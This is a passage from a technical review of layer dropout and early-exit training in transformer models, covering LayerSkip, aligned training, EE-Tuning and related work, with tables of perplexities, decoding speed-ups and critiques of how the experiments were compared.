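The 0.06% improvement in the table is a difference of only 0.002 in the loss, which means little without repeated runs. The improvement was clearer in the 1.8B model, where a maximum dropout rate of 0.6 saved 15% of the computation and lowered the loss from 1.849 to 1.836. In the 3.9B model, a maximum rate of 0.8 saved 20% but raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745. The 8.2B model saved 25% with a maximum rate of 0.99, but no counterpart was trained without dropout, so the effect on its loss is unknown. The ICML conference abstract of the same work claimed a lower loss for the 3.9B model, which the September figures do not support.

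When the smaller models were trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, the recommended schedule typically kept the loss within about 0.5% of the loss from ordinary training. At 3.9B parameters, the model with layer dropout did better on some standard question-answering and reasoning tasks and worse on others.

Elhoushi and colleagues also plot loss against computation and find that layer dropout gives lower loss for most of training. This comparison probably overstates the benefit. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, note that a model usually performs best only after its learning rate has fallen to its final value. If a model with layer dropout finishes with 80% of the computation, the ordinary model at the same point on the plot still has a fifth of its training left. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary model whose learning-rate schedule ends at that point.

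### Removing layers from the finished model

Dropping layers during training slightly worsens the full model but has a large effect on its middle layers. Elhoushi and colleagues removed layers from the trained models without retraining them. In one test they skipped every second layer, and in the other they exited three quarters of the way up, which is in effect a logit lens reading. The table gives their validation losses as perplexities, and the last column gives the speed-up from self-speculative decoding, in which some of the model's layers draft tokens for the full model to check.

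| Model | Highest drop rate | All layers | Every second layer skipped | Exit at three quarters | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | none | 6.4 | 71 | 52 | 1.10× |
| 1.8B | 0.6 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 1.34× |
| 3.9B | none | 5.7 | 630 | 46 | 1.02× |
| 3.9B | 0.8 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 1.54× |
| 8.2B | 0.99 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 1.55× |

Skipping every second layer tests whether the remaining layers can still use each other's output. In the ordinary 3.9B model they mostly cannot, since perplexity rises more than a hundredfold. After training with layer dropout, it rises by less than 50%. Direct readability, measured in the early-exit column, also improves greatly. In the 3.9B model with dropout, skipping 20 scattered layers raises perplexity about as much as skipping the last ten, which again fits the prediction that skipping consecutive layers does more harm.

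In the 8.2B model the order reverses, and the early exit does better although it still uses more layers than the other test. The schedule suggests why the exit works so well. If $s$ is the fraction of training completed, the chance that the last $k$ layers are all missing is

$$(1-s)^k \prod_{l=L-k}^{L-1} q_{\max}\frac{l}{L-1}$$

At the first training step, layer dropout removes all of the last ten of the 3.9B model's 40 layers for 3.0% of sequences, and the average over training is 0.28%. For the last 13 of the 8.2B model's 52 layers, the figures are 16% and 1.2%. A uniform drop rate of 0.2 would remove ten given layers together for about one sequence in ten million. High drop rates near the top act as a weak exit loss, because the output head often receives vectors from middle layers during training and the loss scores the resulting predictions. However, model size and drop rate rise together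 in the table, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the low exit loss at 8.2B.

The difference between tolerating skipped layers and exiting early is clearer in the smaller models. Besides uniform and rising drop rates, Elhoushi and colleagues tried an alternating pattern, in which only every second layer could be dropped. For the same saving in computation, this pattern made the models most tolerant of skipped intermediate layers, but only the uniform and rising rates improved early exit.

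The alternating pattern skips odd-numbered layers, counting from 0. The three model sizes in this comparison have 13, 17 and 23 layers, so the last layer is always even-numbered and training never skips it. The output head therefore never receives an earlier layer's vector directly. Layers learned to work without their neighbours, but their vectors became no more readable to the head. This is probably the cleanest result in these experiments on how tolerance to missing layers relates to readability, because the models differ only in which layers they drop.

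It also limits what skip tests can show about the format of the stream. A model might still work with a layer skipped because all its layers write in a common format, or because several layers do overlapping work and the rest make up for the missing one. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, propose the second kind of explanation for ordinary dropout, which sets individual numbers in the network to zero instead of skipping layers. With one of two editing methods, facts were harder to change in their BERT models trained with dropout, and they suggest that these models store several independent copies of a fact. They did not test that directly, and nobody has shown that layer dropout has the same effect.

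### After the dropout has faded

With the falling schedule, the model finishes training with all its layers present. If ordinary training pushed middle layers away from a readable format, some of the benefit of layer dropout should disappear as the drop rate approaches zero. Elhoushi and colleagues found that models trained on this schedule were still much better at early exit than models trained without dropout. At the same saving in computation, they did as well as models trained with a constant drop rate, and sometimes better.

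Decoding speeds also show that models still tolerate skipped layers after the drop rate falls. At 906M parameters, a constant schedule with a maximum rate of 0.2 and a falling schedule that starts at 0.4 both save 10% of the computation. The constant schedule gave a decoding speed-up of 1.32 times, and the falling one gave 1.29. At 503M, the speed-ups were 1.22 and 1.20. Elhoushi and colleagues conclude that the average drop rate over training predicts how well a model tolerates missing layers.

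So the ordinary loss did little to undo this tolerance, at least over the last part of these runs. This suggests that ordinary training does not push strongly against readable middle layers. But the dropout rate reaches zero only at the last step, so a long stretch of training with no dropout would be a harder test.

### Trained exits and decoding speeds

Layer dropout also seems to change what a separately trained adapter can extract from a model's intermediate layers. Elhoushi and colleagues froze models of up to 906M parameters, added a transformer layer as an adapter at each of several exits, and trained only the adapters to match the final prediction. At every size, the models trained with layer dropout still had lower exit losses than those trained without it, and higher drop rates gave lower losses at the earlier layers.

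That is more than the formulas suggested, since layer dropout does not directly reward recoverable predictions far below the output. Perhaps the earlier layers learned computations that later layers perform in an ordinary model. But this kind of adapter is much more powerful than a tuned lens because it can attend to other token positions and compute things that an affine map cannot. The result may therefore partly reflect how easily one more layer can continue from the middle vector. A tuned lens trained on the same models would separate recoverability from the adapter's added computation, but Elhoushi and colleagues did not train one.

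The decoding speeds measure usefulness to later layers more than readability. To draft tokens, Elhoushi and colleagues did not simply exit early. They searched for a subset of layers that gave the highest speed, using a method called Draft & Verify, and tested the result on short summaries of news articles. For the smaller models they also report the acceptance rate and the time needed to draft one token relative to the full model:

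| Model | Highest drop rate | Acceptance rate | Relative drafting time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | none | 92% | 0.65 | 1.01× |
| 270M | 0.2 | 86% | 0.55 | 1.20× |
| 270M | 0.4 | 89% | 0.48 | 1.35× |
| 504M | none | 90% | 0.66 | 1.03× |
| 504M | 0.2 | 89% | 0.53 | 1.22× |
| 504M | 0.4 | 97% | 0.42 | 1.43× |
| 906M | none | 94% | 0.66 | 1.06× |
| 906M | 0.2 | 98% | 0.49 | 1.32× |
| 906M | 0.4 | 97% | 0.48 | 1.40× |

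In all these dropout models, the dropout rates rise with depth and stay constant throughout training. The models trained without dropout also reach high acceptance rates, but only because the search left them with more of their layers. Their drafts take about two thirds as long as full decoding, and the time the full model needs to check them cancels almost all of the gain. Layer dropout speeds up decoding because it lets the search remove more layers before the drafts become unreliable. The largest speed-up in the September paper is 1.55 times, for the 8.2B model, whereas the conference abstract gave 1.7.

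### The regularisation objection

Regularisation means any constraint on training that makes a model generalise better to new data. It largely explains layer dropout's effect on the full model's accuracy in the early experiments. WikiText-103 is small, Fan and colleagues describe LayerDrop as a regulariser, and Zhang and He went through their text 186 times. The effect on accuracy therefore reveals little about middle layers specifically.

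When each text appears only once, the evidence that layer dropout helps the full model is much weaker. Kaddour and colleagues retested Progressive Layer Dropping on less than one pass through C4, a large collection of web text, and gave each method the same computing time. After 24 hours, BERT scored 78.6 on GLUE with layer dropping and 78.3 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. T5, a model that reads one text and writes another, did worse with layer dropping at every time limit tested. On a set of written instructions, it scored 34.4 with layer dropping and 38.3 without it after 12 hours, and 38.0 with it and 39.5 without it after 24 hours.

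The training loss was also higher in both models throughout, but that is less informative because it is measured with layers missing, which makes it higher than the loss of the full network. In the 271M model of Elhoushi and colleagues, for example, a drop rate of 0.1 gave a training loss of 2.419 and a validation loss of 2.367, while the ordinary model's two losses were almost identical.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary dropout does similar harm. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a single pass through their data. The models without dropout had lower losses and did better on grammar and question answering. In the larger Pythia model, a higher dropout rate did more harm. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training also hurt, which is a little surprising because layer dropout worked well when its rate fell during training. But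 the two methods remove different things, and Liu and colleagues switched dropout off abruptly instead of reducing it gradually.

The 1.8B model, however, improved slightly with layer dropout, and the 3.9B model became only 0.75% worse in exchange for a 20% saving. But LayerSkip reported a noticeable loss of accuracy from layer dropout on large amounts of text. It is therefore still uncertain whether layer dropout helps a full model that sees each text once, and the answer probably depends on the schedule.

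Layer dropout affects the middle layers whether or not it improves generalisation. In the 3.9B model, the full network got slightly worse, yet the perplexity with every second layer missing fell from 630 to 8.4, so better generalisation cannot explain the drop. Layer dropout is still a regulariser in a broader sense because, as Hayou and Ayed's approximation shows, it penalises a network for relying too much on any one layer, but this penalty specifically affects how layers work together. A general improvement would also be hard to reconcile with the results of the alternating pattern, which made models more tolerant of skipped layers but left early exit as poor as before.

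## Experiments that train intermediate layers to predict the output

An early exit's predictions can improve because its head has learned to decode the layer below it, or because that layer has changed. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which weights the exit loss could update. Some studies train the whole network, with either a separate head for each exit or one shared head. Others freeze the network and train only the heads.

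### Separate heads for each exit

Exit losses come from image recognition. In 2015, Lee and colleagues attached classifiers to the hidden layers of image networks to help those layers learn, and called the result deeply supervised nets. A year later, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung used similar classifiers, on side branches, to save computation. Their network, BranchyNet, stops processing an image as soon as one of these classifiers is confident enough.

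Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, applied the idea to machine translation. Their model has an encoder, which processes the German sentence, and a decoder, which writes the English one token at a time. They put an output head after each of the decoder's six layers and trained everything on a weighted average of the six losses. For comparison, they trained six ordinary models with one to six decoder layers. The table gives validation scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

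| Prediction after decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models, one for each depth | 34.2 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| One model, equal loss weights | 34.1 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| One model, weights proportional to depth | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| One model, weights inversely proportional to depth | 34.7 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 35.8 | 35.8 |

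With equal weights, the single model beats the ordinary models at every exit except the first. The choice of weights mostly affects exits at the bottom of the decoder. Shifting weight from late exits to early ones raises the score by 2.5 points at the first exit and lowers it by 0.5 at the last.

The scores also show that this task needs little decoder depth. An ordinary decoder with one layer scores within 1.7 points of one with six, probably because the encoder, which every model has in full, does much of the processing. Elbayad and colleagues also did not attach new heads to the ordinary six-layer decoder. Heads trained afterwards might have extracted equally good predictions from its middle layers. The table therefore shows that three layers are enough for a good translation, but not that the exit losses changed what those layers compute.

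The experiment is more informative about whether later layers can use an earlier layer's output. If a token exits after layer 2, the later layers never process it, but they still need a vector for it when subsequent tokens attend to it. Elbayad and colleagues therefore copy the layer-2 vector upwards. With a random exit for every token, the model scored 35.5, almost the same as its average over fixed exits (35.6), although it had never received copied vectors in training. Training with copied vectors gave a slightly lower score of 35.3. Elbayad and colleagues suspect that copying works without such training because residual connections already carry features from lower layers upwards.

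They then trained a small classifier to decide after each layer whether to stop. On the test set, the best version scored 34.7, about the same as the ordinary six-layer model, while using an average of 1.42 decoder layers per token. Wang, Xiao and Zhu (2020), in *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained one translation model for 24 depth configurations. They report that it did better than both individually trained models and LayerDrop, so training the intended depths may work better than dropping layers at random.

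### Exits added to a frozen model

Training a large language model with early exits from scratch is expensive. The EE-LLM framework made it possible at the scale of ordinary large models by distributing the work over many GPUs, but most people have only a finished model to start from. *EE-Tuning* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore freezes the model and trains only the exits. It applies this method to Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using about 1.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training data.

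Each exit has its own unembedding matrix. A normalisation can come before the matrix, and a feed-forward network or a complete transformer layer can come before the normalisation. Pan and colleagues recommend initialising these parts with copies from the original model. Before tuning, an exit with a copied normalisation and unembedding matrix is the logit lens. Adding a copy of the last layer makes the untuned exit equivalent to the original model with the layers between the exit and the last layer skipped. Its predictions then test whether the last layer can use the earlier vector.

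After tuning, the models ran 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast on various tasks, with comparable or better scores. The tuning didn't change the layers, so the logit lens gives the same results as before. The speed-up shows that a trained reader can extract many of an ordinary model's predictions before the final layer. It doesn't measure how good the average early prediction is, because the model stops at an exit only when the prediction there has high confidence.

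These readers are also powerful, since each new unembedding matrix for the 7B model has about 131 million parameters, and some exits add a whole transformer layer, like the adapters that Elhoushi and colleagues trained. Unlike a tuned lens, the exits are also trained to predict the text itself, so they can pick up regularities that the model never uses. Balcony (2025) also keeps the model frozen and adds a transformer layer at each exit, but trains that layer to match the final prediction.

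*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) also adds exits to a frozen model. Freezing guarantees only that the full model's output stays the same, not "monotonic accuracy with deeper computation", as the paper claims. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *SimLens*. When they read Llama-3.1-8B's answers directly from its layers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy was 71.9% after layer 29 of 32 but only 63.0% after the last layer.

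Ma and colleagues also found that an ordinary model can hold a lot of information that its output head can't decode. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on question answering, without any exit loss. At a chosen layer, SimLens keeps only the vectors of the start token and the last token of the prompt, and runs them through the remaining layers. The start token comes before the question and can't attend to it, so everything the later layers receive about the question must come from the last token's vector.

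In LLaMA-7B, SimLens answered 84.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly from layer 16, while applying the output head directly to that layer scored 0.0%. The lower half of the model had already computed the information that the upper half uses to answer, but in a form that the output head could not decode. If an exit loss raised the direct score at layer 16 from 0% to 85%, that alone would not show that the lower layers had learned anything new.

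The upper layers may still help turn this information into an answer, and the method covers only questions with a one-token answer. SimLens's advantage over the logit lens also varies between models. On ARC, a set of science questions, it was 14.8 percentage points at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 39.6 points at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### One head for every exit

Elbayad and colleagues trained a larger English–French model with a shared head on 35.5 million sentence pairs. Its best exit scored 43.6 BLEU, compared with 43.4 for an ordinary six-layer decoder, so sharing the head did not prevent good translations. The six exits lengthened training by only about 1%.

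In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) used a shared head on T5 models with eight decoder layers, fine-tuned to summarise news, translate and answer questions. They weighted each exit's loss in proportion to its depth, from 2.8% for the first exit to 22.2% for the last. They found that this mostly preserved the full model's performance.

One experiment measured how early the final answer appears by letting each token exit at the first layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. A real system could not do this because it would need to know the final prediction in advance. When summarizing news, tokens needed an average of 1.53 of the eight layers, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. The average was 1.3 layers for translation and 1.2 for question answering. A practical rule based on the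 exit's confidence made generation up to about three times as fast.

These exits are very early, but the encoder again runs in full. Schuster and colleagues also give no such figures for a T5 fine-tuned without exit losses, so we can't tell from their results how much the losses contributed. How well early exits work also depends on the model. A 12-layer T5 failed completely at question answering when it always stopped after one or two decoder layers.

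Schuster and colleagues also tested how later layers can use copied vectors. Attention looks up information through keys and values, which are vectors that each layer computes from the residual stream. When every layer computed its own keys and values from the first-layer vectors of earlier tokens, the summaries scored 38.31, almost the same as the full model's score. When later layers reused the exit layer's keys and values, the score fell to 23.02. Later layers could thus use a much earlier residual stream, but only if they computed the keys and values with their own weights.

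### Aligned training compared with ordinary training

Jiang and colleagues present aligned training as the first multi-exit method with a single head, although the English–French model and the T5 models already used a single head. More importantly, they train the same network with and without exit losses and apply its own output head at every layer, a comparison missing from the earlier work.

Aligned training, as they ran it, does not weight all layers equally. Apart from one comparison, the weight of layer $l$ is

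$$w_l = \frac{2l}{L(L+1)}$$

In the image models, Jiang and colleagues also alternate between this loss and the ordinary loss at each training step. Earlier work had found that training on exit losses alone made the last layer less accurate. Over two steps, the last layer of a 12-layer network therefore receives about 58% of the weight, and layer 6 receives only 3.8%.

Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S, an image transformer with 12 layers, on CIFAR-10 and defined its effective depth as the first layer at which the output head reaches a chosen accuracy. With ordinary training, accuracy on the training images kept rising until the last layer, so the effective depth was 12. Aligned training puts only fairly weak pressure on the intermediate layers, but it reduced the effective depth to about 7. On ImageNet, aligned training also made the middle layers more accurate and more similar to the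 last layer, but the effective depth was greater than on CIFAR-10 because the task is harder.

Geva and colleagues (2022) described a related measure, the saturation event. This is the point from which the top prediction stays the same through the end of the network. Aligned training moved these events to earlier layers in both image and language models. The test uses the output head, so it counts only directly readable predictions. A prediction can also saturate early and still be wrong.

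The effect on the final prediction is harder to judge. On ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues let each image exit once the head was confident enough. The ordinary model was 80.28% accurate, with most images going through all the layers. The aligned model was 77.96% accurate and ran 1.36 times as fast, using an average of about 8.8 layers per image. The loss of 2.3 percentage points includes both mistakes from stopping early and any harm to the last layer. In the comparison of loss weights, equal weights made early layers more accurate and the last layer less accurate than weights that rise with depth, so there is some trade-off between early and late exits.

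Performance seems to suffer less in language models, although the evidence is limited. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on six GLUE tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and whether two questions have the same meaning. The aligned version did better than the ordinary one at every layer, including the last. But its head predicts a task label, not the next token.

The GPT-2 experiment is closer to the usual logit lens. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer model on WikiText-103 for 40,000 steps of eight 256-token sequences, or about 82 million tokens, which is less than one pass through the data. Aligned training gave the middle layers lower perplexity and higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning did, and text generated from them was more coherent and less repetitive. The run was short and used a low learning rate, which suggests that weights with more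 readable middle layers lie fairly close to the pretrained ones.

### The theorem about similarity

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues, that layers grow steadily more similar to the last one, depends on the vectors moving along a shortest path. In the proof, this means a straight line covered in equal steps:

$$h_l = \Big(1-\frac{l}{L}\Big)h_0 + \frac{l}{L}\,h_L$$

Every vector on this line is a mixture of $h_0$ and $h_L$, and the share of $h_L$ grows with depth, so the vector turns steadily towards $h_L$. If both ends have length 1, $c$ is the cosine between them and $x = l/L$, then

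$$\frac{d}{dx}\cos(h_l, h_L) = \frac{(1-c^2)(1-x)}{\|h_l\|^3}$$

This is positive before the last layer unless the two ends point in the same or exactly opposite directions. The published proof has an error in one derivative, but its conclusion is correct.

The assumption is much more doubtful. On a straight line with equal steps, every layer adds the same vector, $(h_L - h_0)/L$. This does not fit well with the abrupt change that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer. Equal steps could produce such a jump only if the final vector were far longer than the initial one. But then the stream would already point in almost its final direction after the first layer, and the logit lens would work well from the start, which it does not.

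Jiang and colleagues found that, in both image datasets, average similarity rose steadily as layers got closer together, although for a few images the vectors of distant layers pointed in partly opposite directions. These measurements do not depend on the theorem, because similarity can also rise with depth on many curved paths.

According to a further theorem, the probability of the correct class rises when similarity to the last layer rises, which would explain saturation events. The proof assumes that consecutive vectors have the same length and that the output head's rows for the $K$ classes are spread at equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. This requires at least $K-1$ dimensions. DeiT-S has 384, which is enough for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens, so saturation events in language models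 need another explanation. Jiang and colleagues did observe them, using only one prompt, in two Llama 3 models that they had not trained with exit losses.

### Whether the layers changed

Layer-wise accuracy and similarity to the last layer cannot show whether a middle layer holds a better prediction or the same one in a more readable format. Some of Jiang and colleagues' other measurements can distinguish the two, at least for images.

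One of them compares how widely a layer's vectors scatter within each class with how far apart the classes are:

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between class averages, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that works even when the classes do not fill the whole space. Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. Rotating all the vectors, for example to align them with the output head, leaves the value unchanged. Aligned training lowered the value throughout the network, so it must have done more than rotate the middle vectors. But some other linear changes can also lower the value, so the result does not completely rule out that a tuned lens could have extracted equally good predictions from the ordinary model.

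The accuracy of shortened models suggests the same. On CIFAR-10, the aligned 12-layer model, cut to six or nine layers, was slightly more accurate on the training images than ordinary models of those depths, so its lower layers functioned essentially as a complete small network. The ordinary 12-layer model had the same capacity to finish early, but the accuracy of predictions read directly from its layers kept improving up to the last layer.

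Jiang and colleagues also trained DeiT on ImageNet, froze it and fitted a linear classifier to CIFAR-10. The aligned model's layers were again more accurate. The description mentions only "a linear classifier", so each layer may have had its own or all layers may have shared one. Separate classifiers would make this good evidence that the aligned model's middle layers contained more recoverable information, since a linear classifier can compensate for a rotation. With a shared classifier, the result would again partly reflect the layers' format.

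Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the layers similar without scoring their predictions, by penalizing the angle between each middle vector and the last one. This barely improved either similarity or accuracy. They suggest that the penalty was out of balance with the ordinary loss and did nothing to help the vectors distinguish classes. A larger penalty might have worked better, so the experiment does not show that similarity is hard to train directly.

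A comparison of shared and separate heads on ImageNet fits the derivation that separate heads don't force the layers to use the same format. Both gave about the same accuracy at each layer, but the middle layers were more similar to the last one with a shared head. Separate heads did slightly better when images could exit early, with 78.32% accuracy and a 1.42-times speed-up, compared with 77.96% and 1.36 times for the shared head. But separate heads would add many parameters to a language model. Giving each of GPT-2's 12 layers its own head would increase the model from 117 million parameters to 542 million.

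For GPT-2, the results show only that the intermediate layers became easier to read directly. Jiang and colleagues did not apply a tuned lens to the ordinary and aligned versions, so we can't tell whether the exit losses moved the prediction to earlier layers or only changed how the layers encode it.

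## LayerSkip: layer dropout and exit loss tested separately and together

Elhoushi and colleagues developed the LayerSkip recipe in 2024 for self-speculative decoding. It combines layer dropout with an exit loss, both of which could improve early exits. The researchers also trained some models with only one of the two components, which allows a direct comparison on language models with up to seven billion parameters.

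LayerSkip first examines an ordinary Llama 1 7B model completing a short Python function. Applying the output head after each layer showed that the model needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to reach its final token. Even a perfect rule for stopping early would therefore have avoided only about a quarter of the computation. Some tokens that look easy came very late, such as the "for" that opens a loop, which appeared only after the last layer. At another position, "range" was the top prediction after layer 7, but it alternated with "numbers" between layers 22 and 26 before becoming the top prediction again.

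### Drop rates that rise with depth

LayerSkip's drop rates rise exponentially from the first layer to the last:

$$q_l = q_{\max}\big(2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1\big)$$

Training never skips layer 0, and it skips the last layer with probability $q_{\max}$. With 32 layers and a maximum of 0.1, a pass skips about 1.4 layers on average, or 4.4% of the stack. In a short comparison of about 2,500 steps, Elhoushi and colleagues found that rates that rise with depth gave a lower training loss than a uniform rate with the same average. The documentation for *torchtune.modules.prepare layer dropout*, a function in PyTorch's training library, lists the exponential rule as an option alongside uniform and linear rates.

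Elhoushi and colleagues keep these rates constant when they start from a pretrained model. When they train from scratch, they multiply every rate by $2^{t/(T-1)}-1$, which rises from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. This is the opposite of the falling schedule that *Don't Drop Dropout* later recommended. It also makes dropout very light. A 24-layer model with a maximum rate of 0.1 skips about one layer per pass at the end of training, but less than half a layer on average over the whole run.

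In the 32-layer example, the chance that dropout skips all 16 upper layers for a given sequence is about 2 in $10^{19}$. Further training of Llama 2 7B used 12.8 million sequences, so the output head almost certainly never received a vector straight from layer 16 through dropout. If layer dropout at such rates makes the middle layer more readable, it must do so indirectly.

### Exit losses and their weights

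The exit losses use one shared head and the weighted sum $\sum_l w_l\,C(h_l)$. Before normalisation, the weights are

$$w_l = \begin{cases} e_{\text{scale}}\,\dfrac{l(l-1)}{2} & \text{for } l < L \\[6pt] (L-1) + e_{\text{scale}}\,\dfrac{(L-1)(L-2)}{2} & \text{for } l = L \end{cases}$$

and the weights of the exits active at a given step are then divided by their total. The setting $e_{\text{scale}}$ lies between 0, which gives the ordinary loss, and 1. Later exits get more weight because prediction is easier there.

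With 32 layers and an $e_{\text{scale}}$ of 0.2, the last exit has a weight of 124, and the other 31 have a combined weight of 992. The final prediction therefore gets only a ninth of the total weight. Halving $e_{\text{scale}}$ raises its share to only 13.5%.

Elhoushi and colleagues found that activating every exit at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. In a 7B model, 31 additional readings through the unembedding matrix add roughly 60% to the computation in the forward pass. They therefore activate only some exits at a time, using one of two schedules. The rotating schedule activates every $R$-th exit and shifts the selection by one layer at each step. The gradual schedule starts with the last exit and adds the next lower one at regular intervals, until all are active halfway through training.

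The paper does not specify whether the last exit stays active throughout the rotation, and the answer makes a large difference. For the settings used with Llama 2 7B ($e_{\text{scale}} = 0.2$ and $R = 8$), the average shares of the loss would be:

| Exit after layer | All exits always active | Every eighth exit, rotating | Every eighth exit, plus always the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
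| 16 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 24 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 31 | 8.3% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 32 (last) | 11.1% | 7.4% | 50.6% |

Rotation was meant to protect the final prediction, but it would lower the last exit's share of the weight if that exit were rotated like the others. If the last exit is always active, it gets about half of the weight.

The settings for other models also suggest that the last exit is always active. The 24-layer model trained from scratch used $R = 23$. If its last exit had rotated too, its final prediction would have received a loss only once every 23 steps, yet that prediction was about as good as an ordinary model's. One permanent exit and one rotating exit would also explain why the paper counts $L/R$ readings per step, rounded up, which is two here. But for 32 layers and $R = 8$, the same formula gives four, while a permanent last exit would usually bring the count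 to five.

The public code does not settle the question. A December 2024 copy of the official README on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, describes the training code as work in progress. A user's training script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face always includes the last layer's loss and adds the loss from one other exit, chosen in rotation, with equal weight on both. This script is one person's version of the recipe, not a record of the original runs.

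### Llama models after further training

Elhoushi and colleagues continued the training of Llama 2 7B and 13B with both components for about 52 billion tokens, some 2.6% of the two trillion that these models had already seen. They later did the same with Llama 3 8B, for 419 billion tokens, and with Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text when the output head reads the layer halfway up and when it reads the last one:

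| Model | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, LayerSkip | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 | 10.5 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 | 22.1 | 8.52 | 8.38 |

Further training lowers the cross-entropy loss at the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, layer 16, from 7.55 to 2.09, while the loss at the last layer stays at 1.46. This removes about nine tenths of the gap between the two, although the exit after layer 16 received only about 1.4% of the loss weight. The proportion is similar in Llama 3 8B. Exits on nearby layers surely helped, but the change is still very large for an exit with so little direct weight.

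The Llama 3 models started from a much worse position. On source code, the middle layer of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 295,000, whereas uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give about 128,000, so the layer was confidently predicting wrong tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary is only a quarter as large, which makes exact comparisons of perplexity between the two families misleading, but a fourfold difference in vocabulary cannot explain a 58-fold difference in perplexity on Wikipedia.

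The scores on tasks, in percent, improve less evenly. Each cell gives the score of the original model and then that of the LayerSkip version:

| Task | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Llama 2 7B, last layer | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Llama 3 8B, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 62.2 → 75.7 | 77.4 → 77.8 | 62.3 → 79.5 | 83.3 → 84.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 31.5 → 43.8 | 57.0 → 56.6 | 28.0 → 44.8 | 60.0 → 59.2 |
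| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 38.9 → 40.2 | 46.0 → 43.1 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (open answers) | 0.06 → 4.07 | 25.1 → 23.2 | 0 → 4.63 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| TriviaQA (open answers) | 0.62 → 11.8 | 58.5 → 56.8 | 0 → 14.8 | 65.5 → 62.5 |

On BoolQ, all four original models scored 62.2% or 62.3% at the middle layer, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question, so the scores probably overstate their ability at that layer. On MMLU, the original Llama 2 13B answered 49.2% of the questions correctly at the middle layer, compared with 55.2% at the last layer, even though its middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia was 507.

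A layer can do well on a multiple-choice test but have poor perplexity because the test compares only the scores of the permitted answers, while perplexity suffers whenever the output head wrongly favours an unrelated token. If the middle vector has an offset that raises the scores of many irrelevant tokens but affects the permitted answers about equally, perplexity can be terrible while the choice remains correct. Some information that looks unreadable when measured by perplexity is therefore already readable enough to choose among given answers.

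Open-ended answers remain poor even after LayerSkip training. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that these answers take many tokens and that one mistake can lead to others. If a layer chose each token correctly 60% of the time, independently, it would get a whole five-token answer right only 8% of the time. Compounding errors may not be the only cause, though. When the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B exits after layer 20 and continues a sentence about the capital of Egypt, it writes fluently about a big city full of tourist attractions but never names Cairo. The original model, at the same exit, only repeats the word "Egyptian". Perhaps LayerSkip training taught the layers up to this exit to produce grammatical text, while recalling specific facts still depended on the layers above.

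### The cost at the last layer

Llama 2 appears to lose little accuracy. The 7B model lost 2.9 percentage points on MMLU and about two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but gained 2.5 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The 13B model's scores mostly rose or fell by a point or two.

Llama 3's scores fell further. The 8B model dropped six points on MMLU and went from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K. The 1B model dropped from 31.2% to 24.8% on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that preserving the last layer's accuracy is harder when the middle layers start out so far from readable, and they see this as a reason to use the recipe from the beginning of training.

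However, the original models did not receive the additional training tokens, so these comparisons mix the effects of LayerSkip with those of more training on different data. The last layer of Llama 3 8B improved on source code, from a perplexity of 2.56 to 2.37, and slightly on Wikipedia, but got worse at exams and mathematics. Ordinary training on the same 419 billion tokens might have produced a similar pattern if the new mixture contained less of the material that helps with exams. It might also have improved perplexity further, in which case LayerSkip left the last layer of Llama 2 worse than ordinary training would have, even though that layer appears unchanged. A third version, trained for equally long without dropout or exit losses, would show how much LayerSkip and the extra training each contributed.

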